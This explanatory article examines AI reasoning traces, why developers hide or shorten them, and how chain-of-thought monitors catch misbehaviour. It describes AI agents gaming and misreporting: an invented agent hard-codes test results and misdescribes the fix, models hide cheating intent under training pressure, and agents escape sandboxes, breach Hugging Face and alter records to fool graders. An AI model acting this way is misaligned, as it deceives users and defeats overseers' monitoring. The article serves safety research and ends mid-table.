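# Hiding and Shortening AI Reasoning: Commercial Pressure and Safety Monitoring

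## What a reasoning trace is and who can read it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Those steps are its chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace, which researchers call "raw" when nobody has edited or shortened it. The most advanced AI models now work this way, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), a short paper from an industry body that works on AI safety. Safety teams read traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to deceive the user, before the model acts. The companies that sell these models have commercial reasons to keep the trace from outsiders, shorten it, or have the model reason without writing anything down. Those choices affect who can check on a model and how much written reasoning is available to them.

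### Text as working memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from all the text so far, adds it to the text, and repeats. A reasoning model produces the trace this way first, then the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's systems, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for a trace, depending on the problem.

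Nearly all leading systems use the Transformer, a network in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, once for each token. Computation for a later token can use what lower layers worked out for earlier tokens, but results from near the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the token that the network writes and then takes back in as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before, must pass through the written text at some point, so the trace serves as the model's working memory.

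Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to reasoning in the company's Claude models, uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method divides repeatedly, using each remainder in the next division: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 with no remainder, so the answer is 21. The second division cannot start until the first has produced 147. Once the model has written "147", it can read the number in at its first layer and use all its layers for the next step. A model may handle numbers this small without writing out the steps, but as the chain of dependent steps grows, it runs out of layers.

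People can usually read the trace, because models learn from human writing and tend to use the trace much as a person uses notes, but it doesn't have to be readable. Korbak and colleagues therefore say only that humans can understand it "by default". They also distinguish steps the model must write down to finish the task from steps it writes out of habit and could have done silently. A trace can therefore leave out reasoning that mattered, even on a hard task, if that reasoning was short enough to happen inside the network.

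### One coding task and the records it leaves

Suppose an engineer at an online shop uses a coding agent: a model that can run commands and edit files as well as write text. A software company sells the agent, and the agent runs on a reasoning model that the company rents from the model's developer. The engineer reports that two invoice tests are failing and asks the agent to make the tests pass. (The case is invented, including every line of the model's text below.) The agent opens the test file and runs all forty tests, and the model then writes this raw trace:

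> There are two failures, both in the invoice tests. One total should be 107.53 but came out as 107.52, so the code rounds each line and not the total. The fix belongs in round_money(), but refunds and payroll call that too and I'd have to check them all. Maybe I could change only the invoice path? No, it uses the same function. The tests only look at two orders. If I return 107.53 for one and 88.10 for the other, everything passes. That isn't really a fix, but the request was to get the tests passing. I'll do that and call it edge cases.

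The model then makes tool calls, which are requests to act on files, programs or websites. One edits the invoice code so that it returns those two amounts for those two orders. Another runs the tests again, and all forty pass. The final answer reads: "All 40 tests now pass. I updated the invoice calculation to handle two rounding edge cases."

The developer may also supply a reasoning summary, a shorter, rewritten version of the raw trace that users see instead. In this example, the summary might read, "Traced both failures to rounding in the invoice code, considered changing the shared rounding function, and updated the invoice calculation so that the tests pass." Every clause is true, but the summary omits the sentence "That isn't really a fix" and the plan to describe the shortcut as something else. Another summary of the same trace might include both.

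Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, arrange records of a model's reasoning by their distance from its computation. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it runs, are closest. The raw trace is next, followed by a processed version such as a summary, and then the explanation the user sees on screen. Each step away from the computation can lose information needed for oversight. Summarising may remove hedges, reversals and self-corrections, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

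### Who sees which record

The four parties in the invented case have very different access to the reasoning trace. The table shows what each can usually see when a developer keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to it.

| Party | Raw trace | Tool calls | Reasoning summary | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditor | If the developer grants it | In its own test runs | If the developer supplies it | In its own test runs |
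| Business customer (the software company) | No | Yes | Often, on request | Yes |
| End user (the engineer) | No | What the product displays | What the product displays | Yes |

Business customers pay for the trace but cannot read it. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens at the output rate and does not expose them. Customers can request a summary, though for some models they may first have to verify their organisation. Anthropic also charges for the full trace and offers no setting that returns it. On its newer models, the summary field is empty unless the customer opts in. A separate model writes the summary, which the reasoning model never receives.

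The customer does hold the whole trace, but in encrypted form. An agent that stops to run a tool needs its earlier reasoning to continue, so Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full text, which the customer's software sends back unchanged with the next request. OpenAI offers the same arrangement to customers whose requests it does not store. In the invented case, the software company could have "That isn't really a fix" stored on its own servers without being able to read it.

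The software company decides whether the engineer sees the summary or only the answer. Anthropic also offers a setting for agent products that hides the reasoning and shows a status line at each step. The model writes these status lines for the person watching, separately from its reasoning, and the customer again receives a summary of each one. The engineer might see "Found the rounding problem, updating the invoice code" while the agent types in the two fixed amounts.

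An outside auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. An auditor with this access can give the agent a similar task and read the resulting trace.

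The usual labels for auditors' access don't reliably indicate whether it covers traces, and an auditor who reports "black-box" access may have read every trace or none. Black-box access means sending a model inputs and examining the outputs, while "white-box" access extends to the network's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places chains of thought in a "gray-box" category between the two. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats the raw trace as an optional part of black-box access.

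When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and read the raw trace as it appears.

### Monitors, and what they can tell

A CoT monitor is a person or, usually, another model that reads the trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. The system around it can block the flagged response, replace it with a safer one or pass it to a human reviewer. An action-only monitor sees the tool calls and outputs but not the trace. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to use a language model to monitor the actions, the trace or both. Davies and Bearman (2026) propose in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers report results for each arrangement, since the difference between the results measures what the trace adds.

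In the invoice case, an action-only monitor can see two fixed amounts appear in the code, which should look odd, but it can't see why they are there. The shop might really have two orders with agreed prices. A CoT monitor can read the reason, as well as the model's plan to describe the edit as something else, which no single tool call reveals. How often this helps in practice has to be tested by experiment.

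Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell, from the evidence available, what a model is doing and whether it is misbehaving. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it in much this way, and counts actions, outputs and anything else an overseer can examine as evidence. Researchers need a narrower definition for experiments. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) adopts an earlier one: "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions".

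A trace may be enough to determine one kind of property but not another. A monitor might need to determine an outcome, such as whether the agent cheated on the tests, or part of the process, such as whether the model considered repairing the shared function. It might also need to determine what led the model to the shortcut. The invented trace only partly explains this, because it includes the wording of the request and the work of checking other code but doesn't show which was decisive. Monitorability also depends on the reader, since a monitor that knows nothing about rounding code may miss what an experienced programmer would catch in the same text.

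Faithfulness is how far the trace reports the causes of the model's answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, requiring that the content of a written step be present in the network's activations and contribute causally to the output. A trace can fall short of this and still be monitorable. Suppose the agent took the shortcut mainly because similar shortcuts already filled the shop's code, and the trace never mentions them. Its account of the causes would be incomplete, but a monitor could still catch the cheating from what the trace does contain. A faithful trace can also fail to be monitorable if it reports the causes in terms the monitor doesn't understand.

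Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires the other's abilities. Traces are useful to rivals for this because they contain the working as well as the answers. Davies and Bearman list preventing distillation among the legitimate reasons for developers to withhold traces.

### Hiding the trace and reducing what it contains

A developer decides who may read the trace. It also decides, through how it designs and trains the model, how much of the reasoning appears in the text. These two decisions have different consequences for oversight, though public discussion of "hidden reasoning" often treats them as one.

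If the developer in the invoice case shows the customer nothing, not even a summary, the raw trace still exists word for word. The developer's own monitor can read it, and the developer could give an auditor access. As long as someone has kept the text, the developer only has to change permissions to undo the concealment.

Suppose instead that the developer had trained the model with a length penalty, which lowers the training reward as the trace grows longer. The trace might then have been "Rounding bug. Hard-code both. Run." This would still show a monitor the shortcut, but not that the model had identified a proper repair or intended to misdescribe the edit. Or suppose the developer had chosen an architecture that lets the network carry out more steps in its activations, for instance by passing information through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. Researchers call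 this latent reasoning, or neuralese. The whole trace might then be "Editing the invoice code", and even the developer would find nothing more in it.

Researchers cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote out, however much access they are given. White-box access would still give them the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, but the Frontier Model Forum judges that methods for interpreting these do not yet give the insight that a readable trace does. The developer can get fuller text only in future sessions, and only by training the model differently or building it on another architecture.

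Customers can adjust how much a given model writes. OpenAI offers effort settings that run, on some models, from "none" to "xhigh", and a lower setting generally means fewer reasoning tokens. The length of a trace therefore depends partly on the setting chosen for each request, within the range that the model's training and architecture allow. If a session runs at low effort, there is no fuller trace to consult later. Running the task again at a higher setting produces a trace of a new attempt, in which the model may not take the same shortcut.

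## What monitors catch by reading the reasoning

In the invoice case, the model wrote down its plan to pass off a shortcut as a fix. Safety teams can rely on reading traces only if models also write down worse plans, on harder tasks, without being asked. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues gave reasons to expect this and explained why it might not last. Their paper had 41 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organizations.

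### Necessity and propensity

Their argument starts from how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. If the score depends only on the final answer, training doesn't reward the model for making its trace look good, so an intention that would lower the score if it appeared in the answer can stay in the trace. When users told earlier chatbots to "think step by step", the reasoning was ordinary output, under the same pressure to seem helpful and harmless as the rest.

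Some problems, such as a long divisor problem, take more steps than a model's layers can do, so the model has to write steps out. Korbak and colleagues call this necessity. They expect it to apply to many of the most damaging things a model might do, such as copying its own weights to an outside server unnoticed, because those probably take a lot of planning. They call the weaker tendency to write out steps on easier tasks too propensity. The invoice shortcut is probably propensity, since typing in two fixed amounts takes little thought.

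A clean trace can assure a safety team that a model behaved only if the model needed to write out its steps to misbehave and the monitor would have understood them. If the model could have misbehaved without writing anything down, the monitor might see a clean trace either way. A trace that contains a plan to cheat is useful in both cases. Monitoring that relies on propensity, the model's tendency to write out reasoning even when it doesn't need to, can therefore catch misbehaviour but can't rule it out.

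Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to do a hard task, it could write out the long technical work and leave out a short reason for doing it. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported on newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Some dangerous acts may also need no long reasoning, particularly as people give models more authority. An agent that already controls a company's payments doesn't need an elaborate plan to misdirect one. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how many of the early successes of trace monitoring came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how many from their habit of doing so.

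Latent reasoning would weaken the argument that models need to reason in text, since fewer tasks would require it. Much longer RL training could defeat the monitor even if models still needed text, because a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep that text in legible English. Earlier experiments found that language models can drift away from it.

Training on the trace can also make it less reliable. If developers reward traces for being short, well organised or free of offensive content, the model may write traces that fit the reward but reflect its decisions less closely. This can also happen by accident, because the same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training the answers to please people can change the traces too. Developers may also use a monitor to find cheating and then fix the training tasks that allowed it. Over several training runs, the cheating that remains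 may be the kind the monitor misses. Finally, a model that learns people are reading its trace might leave out any reasoning it doesn't need to write down and disguise the rest.

### An early test of monitoring and of penalising the trace

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks graded by automated tests, and it sometimes found ways to pass the tests without writing a working program. They used a second, weaker model to read its reasoning traces and flag the cheating. The traces often contained phrases like "Let's hack" that made the intention explicit, and the monitor that read them caught much more cheating than one that saw only the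 model's actions.

They then added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, so the model lost reward when its trace revealed cheating. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model still cheated at a substantial rate but stopped writing down its intent to cheat. The traces now looked clean to the monitor, which is worse than having no monitor if anyone trusts the result. Although the models in these experiments are long out of date, the finding explains why several developers say they try not to reward or punish the content of traces during training.

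### Three kinds of test

We can't learn much about monitorability in general from one kind of cheating on one kind of task. Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations at OpenAI to measure it more broadly, which they describe in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). Each evaluation needs a right answer to compare with the monitor's verdict, and they found three ways to get one.

In an intervention evaluation, experimenters run the same task with and without an added element, such as a hint about the answer, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the monitor should be able to find the added element's influence in the reasoning trace. One evaluation adds a patient's own opinion to a medical case. Another adds details such as gender to a chatbot's memory of the user and checks whether its advice changes.

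Process evaluations use problems that have only a few ways to reach the correct answer. In one problem, the model must calculate how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, has to travel to cover 1,000 metres in its average lifetime. Experts listed three valid solutions, each relying on particular results from relativity. A model that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to identify which one from the model's written reasoning.

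An outcome-property evaluation relies on a fact about the result that experimenters can establish without the reasoning trace. For example, they might set a coding task whose tests can be passed only by cheating. If the model passes, it must have cheated, and the monitor should flag it. In another such evaluation, all the model's tools fail, and the experimenters check whether it falsely claims to have finished.

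### How the score works

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of misbehaving sessions the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of well-behaved sessions it doesn't flag. In a hypothetical set of 100 coding sessions, the model cheats in 20. A monitor that flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80 has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.9, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The table compares this monitor with three variations.

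| Case | Cheating sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Score | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor above | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Same monitor, ten times as many honest sessions | 16 of 20 | 80 of 800 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Monitor that flags everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Monitor that flags half at random | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.25 | 20% |

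The score stays at 0.72 when cheating becomes rarer. Guan and colleagues wanted this property because models cheat at different rates, and a fair comparison shouldn't favour the one that cheats more often. The drawback, visible in the last column, is that a safety team can't tell from a good score how many false alarms it will face when nearly all sessions are honest.

Intervention evaluations need an adjustment, because a model may give the hinted answer without having used the hint. Suppose it picks a particular option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. It could account for more, since the model may also have used the hint when it would have picked that option anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor full credit for recall if it flags at least 71%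 of those answers, and proportionally less if it flags fewer, so flagging about 35% gets half credit. Process evaluations lack a reliable set of negatives, because a model can choose a valid method and then make an arithmetic mistake, so their score is just the true positive rate.

### What reading the trace adds

Across all effort settings, monitors that saw only the reasoning trace did significantly better than action-only monitors, even though they couldn't see what the model had done. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Guan and colleagues also gave monitors more time to reason about each case, and the monitors' verdicts improved faster with the extra time when they had the trace. This would especially help a developer that has to watch a strong model with a weaker one.

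Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and the same model became more monitorable at higher effort settings. A smaller model that writes more can sometimes replace a larger one that writes little, at some extra cost. Guan and colleagues warn that monitorability is generally quite low when monitors have only actions or short traces. Customers who lower the effort setting to save money therefore move into the range where monitoring works worst.

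Monitorability rose early in two large RL training runs, those of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex run. It tended to be higher when the reasoning traces were longer. Two runs are too few to show how much more RL training could be done before the traces stopped being readable.

The monitor's score for detecting sandbagging appeared to decline during the o3 training run because of a measurement error. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly, in this case because the experimenters have told it that showing dangerous knowledge will keep it from being released. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging late in training. Chance differences between a few dozen attempts looked like small effects of the warning, and the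 monitor was marked down for failing to detect an influence that wasn't there. The researchers now use some attempts to decide whether an effect exists and separate ones to compute the score. With that correction, the late results no longer qualify for reporting.

To check that their tests could detect real damage, Guan and colleagues also trained models to hide their reasoning. They rewarded one model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability score fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, but the score kept falling after the length had stabilised, and some traces shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised a second model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking, and its monitorability dropped noticeably in only one of the 13 evaluations. This is mildly reassuring, because the effects of accidental pressure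 on the trace may not spread to every subject, but a developer with a narrow set of tests could easily miss the damage.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports very low monitorability on Scruples, an evaluation that looks for models tailoring moral judgements to please the user. In the evaluation with broken tools, Guan and colleagues found models that lied about completing the task and left no sign of the lie in the trace. Claiming to have finished takes no planning, so the model had no need to write anything down, and the argument from necessity predicts that monitoring will fail in such cases.

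All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading traces from other OpenAI models. The comparison with other companies' models covered only tasks without tools and the few leading models whose raw traces outsiders could read.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were running in an internal OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, but could download software packages through an internal server. They used the server to leave one another messages, and from 8 July they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging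 Face might hold answers to their tasks, found login credentials that other people had exposed online, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

A year earlier, Korbak and colleagues had thought it unlikely that current AI systems could carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. They had also argued that AI systems would need written reasoning to cause serious harm, and they had in mind this kind of operation, which lasts days and involves many dependent steps. The agents did write down their reasoning. OpenAI reviewed traces, actions and outputs from millions of past sessions and found that the models had been "highly explicit" in their traces about trying to deceive the automated grader. Some tried to erase or alter records to hide from the grader that they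 had cheated to get the answer.

The traces also helped OpenAI find out where the behaviour came from. Reviewers found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased over the training runs behind the main model involved. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. Impossible tasks also made such behaviour more likely during ExploitGym, where 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board.

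METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated separately. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, and that they found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Anyone using stored transcripts as evidence will need to check that claim in each case, because a monitor can't catch much from a record the agent was able to rewrite.

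None of this reading happened in time. OpenAI had used CoT monitoring mainly on its internal coding agents, and it wasn't running its misbehaviour monitors on these evaluations. The live warnings began on 27 June, when a security tool detected an agent scanning the network. On 5 July the package server collapsed under the agents' traffic, and a system alert followed. On 19 July the security tool detected unusual requests involving login identities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board about a month before the June alert. Staff who investigated the June alert traced it to the message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. Better monitoring would have given them more evidence, but they already had enough to stop the run.

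### How much of the new alert comes from traces

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. In October it announced that, in the replay, the system alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that this would have given responders time to step in before the models reached external services.

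The 30 minutes can't be credited to CoT monitoring alone, because the system uses several kinds of evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes four layers. Probes, small classifiers trained to recognise patterns in a model's activations, screen the traffic first. A reviewing model then examines the agent's recent conversation, including its trace and tool use. Next, an investigating agent can read the whole session and run code to check what happened. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the session with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

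The reviewer sees what the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest, so the first sign of trouble in the replay may well have come from activations. The reviewer then reads the trace and the tool calls together. Business Today and the other press accounts credit the alert to the whole system. To find out what the traces contributed, OpenAI would have to rerun the replay without the reasoning, the same kind of comparison Guan and colleagues made.

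A monitor that saw only the actions might have caught much of the dangerous behavior. OpenAI offers customers of its coding agent an automatic reviewer that checks risky tool calls before the agent carries them out, and in preliminary tests on sessions from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Breaking out of a sandbox leaves obvious evidence. The reasoning trace probably matters more for telling similar actions apart, because many tool calls in a hacking test look hostile by design and the monitor has to work out which ones go beyond the assigned target. This is an inference from how such tests work, and nobody has published a measurement of it for this incident.

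The replay is also weaker evidence because OpenAI built the new system knowing what had happened, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the result has appeared. A case from September is better evidence because it involved a real escape that the system had not seen before. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. As with the replay, it is unclear how much the reasoning trace contributed.

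Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, draws a harsher conclusion from the episode, arguing that CoT monitoring offers little practical protection because spotting misbehaviour in one session is different from raising useful alerts across millions. The invented monitor in the table, with its 10% false-alarm rate, would flag 100,000 out of a million honest sessions. Guan and colleagues report anecdotally that false alarms from similar monitors have not been a major obstacle on OpenAI's internal coding traffic, but they give no rate.

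Küsters is right about July, when the evidence went unread. His argument is weaker against a layered system that checks most sessions lightly and suspicious ones more closely, and the September case suggests that such a system can work. Its success also depends on how people respond to alerts. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would have made it much harder for the responders in June to let the evaluation continue.

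### When the trace leaves out the cause

The best-known evidence against trusting traces is a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in its trace only 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. If models usually leave out something that decided their answer, a monitor that reads the trace seems to get an incomplete account of their reasoning at best.

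Guan and colleagues reply that monitoring doesn't require a complete record of a model's reasoning. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, so its trace isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that can fill in that fact can still follow the calculation. They add that full faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure, which makes it a poor requirement for a safety tool.

The reply works well for misbehaviour that takes several steps. In the impossible coding tasks, the experimenters could identify cheating sessions from the test results alone, and monitors that read the traces caught most of the cheating. METR (2025) used simple CoT monitoring to find and catalogue reward hacking in its own evaluations, and concluded that the models knew they were going against the user's intentions. The Hugging Face traces support the reply more weakly, because investigators can count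 the deceptions that models wrote down but not those that left no sign. The Anthropic result is less surprising than it first appears, because taking a hint requires almost no reasoning. It shows how unreliable propensity is, but it is weak evidence about tasks where the model has to write.

But the multiplication example makes the reply look stronger than it is. The monitor can fill that gap because it has the missing fact. When a model doesn't disclose a hint, the monitor still has to work out whether the hint affected the answer, even if the hint is visible in the prompt. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the fault lies in what caused the answer, and the answer itself may look perfectly reasonable. This can happen when a model changes its moral verdict to please the user, or gives different financial advice to women. The very low scores on Scruples suggest that faithfulness matters a great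 deal for faults of this sort, and the reply doesn't help with them.

As a partial remedy, Guan and colleagues tried questioning the model afterwards, with its original trace still available to it. They asked, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and the model reasoned in writing before replying. Monitors improved when they could read this new reasoning, especially if the first trace had been short. They improved less when they saw only the reply. The reasoning disclosed more than the replies did, so a monitor without access to it would lose much of the benefit.

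## Hiding the trace so that rivals cannot copy it

A safety team reads a trace to see how a model reached its answer, but a rival company can use the same text to train its own model to reach similar answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now hide the raw traces of their commercial models from customers, though it is less clear how much this protects them from copying.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

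To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects what it writes and trains a second model on the results. Researchers call the model being copied the teacher and the one being trained the student. During training, the student receives a question and the opening of the teacher's text, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the token the teacher actually wrote more probable. Over a whole text, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

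log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's trace followed by those of its answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the question and all earlier tokens. If the teacher's developer hides the trace, the sum includes only the answer's tokens.

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) uses a problem about two vectors, a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). The student has to find the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b. The table splits a solution into four lines and gives each an invented probability to show how a student might do before training. The penalty for each line is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely lines have higher penalties.

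| Text the student has to predict | Student's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors are (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4) | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Their components must be proportional, so (k − 3)/10 = (2k + 2)/(−4) | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Multiplying out gives −24k = 8 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| k = −1/3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| k = −1/3, straight after the question | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The bare answer in the last row has the largest penalty, but it doesn't identify the student's mistake. The student could reduce that penalty just by learning that −1/3 is a likely answer to similar-looking questions. With the four lines of working, most of the penalty falls on the idea the student lacked, that parallel vectors have proportional components, and learning it will help with other problems. Each line is also a small enough step for the student to compute in one pass through its layers, but going straight from the question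 to the answer may be too large a step.

Commercial models usually show some working in their answers. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, set out all of these steps in its answer to the vector problem. A trace also contains the search for a method, the false starts and the checks, so it can be much longer than the answer. The R1 traces that Zhang and colleagues collected average about 6,100 tokens.

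### What students learn from traces, summaries and answers

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let anyone read its traces. It also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these, with seven billion parameters, beat earlier open models on tests of competition mathematics and coding and came close to OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning directly on a smaller model, but training the same base model on R1's output gave better results. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the model finds for itself, and a small model rarely finds long ones.

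Soon afterwards, a model called s1 showed how few traces a student model might need. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with carefully chosen traces. According to Chen and colleagues, the result beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Some of the improvement came from a separate technique that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. A thousand examples are also too few to teach much mathematics, so the traces probably drew out abilities that the Qwen model already had. Even so, a developer that wants to protect its traces has to guard against small leaks as well as large ones.

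Later experiments tested what students could learn without the traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026; *Trace Rewriting* below) includes a comparison on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A small Qwen student scored 74.9% after training on full traces and 6.1% after training on final answers alone. The scores of two students built on Meta's Llama models fell almost as far. Training on final answers alone probably teaches a student to answer without writing out any steps, so it loses the use of its written working memory as well as what the traces would have taught it.

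*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a smaller loss for agents that do tasks on websites. Students trained on full traces completed 41.5% of the test tasks, against 33.6% for students trained on the same actions with the reasoning removed. Success fell further, to 31.0%, when each passage of reasoning was cut off after 500 characters, and to 26.8% when it was cut off after 250, perhaps because students learned to stop in the middle of a thought. In another test, the researchers gave the teacher a larger thinking budget, and the student's success rate dropped to 24.4%. They suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and left only a condensed version for the student to learn from.

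Summaries seem to be poor training data in general. Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen student on R1's output and tested it on JEEBench, a set of hard science and mathematics problems. The student scored 28.3% before training and 43.7% after training on R1's real traces. When trained instead on summaries and answers, it scored 24.0%, and when trained on answers alone, it scored 21.6%, both worse than with no training.

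### How developers closed the trace

OpenAI hid the trace of its first reasoning model, o1, from the start. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced the model on 12 September 2024, lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace as factors in the decision. The company argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, and said it did not want to show users those unfiltered thoughts. It published raw traces for a few example problems and otherwise gave ChatGPT users a model-written summary. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other models trained on reasoning it had paid to develop.

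R1 put pressure on that policy four months later. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 commentary, describes R1's visible reasoning as a hugely popular feature. Chen and colleagues found that by March 2025 ChatGPT was showing more of its models' reasoning than before, although the text was often short and read like a summary. Customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model, still saw no reasoning. Anthropic's API could return the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

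Anthropic began hiding its models' reasoning traces with Claude 4 in May 2025. *Extended thinking*, its guide to those models, explains that the API returns a summary, which keeps the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". The change affected few users at first, because most traces still appeared in full and a smaller model summarised only the longest. Google also replaced Gemini's visible reasoning with summaries in 2025.

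Anthropic described the misuse much more specifically in 2026. *Preserved thinking*, its notice about new limits on its API, says that companies use thousands of fake accounts to extract the abilities of advanced models, "especially thinking". It adds that a model trained this way can gain those abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. That concern is reasonable, because a model trained on another model's output learns only what that text contains, and the company doing the copying need not include refusals. The policy also protects Anthropic's revenue, so it is unclear how much of the secrecy safety alone would justify.

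OpenAI has reasons for hiding traces other than keeping them from rivals. Anyone can read and copy the reasoning of its gpt-oss models, because OpenAI gives away their weights. Still, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells businesses not to show the raw trace to their own users, because it might contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the business gave the model in confidence. It describes the trace as meant for analysis and safety research.

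The table shows what customers could read in late 2026.

| Models | Raw trace | What the API returns in its place |
|---|---|---|
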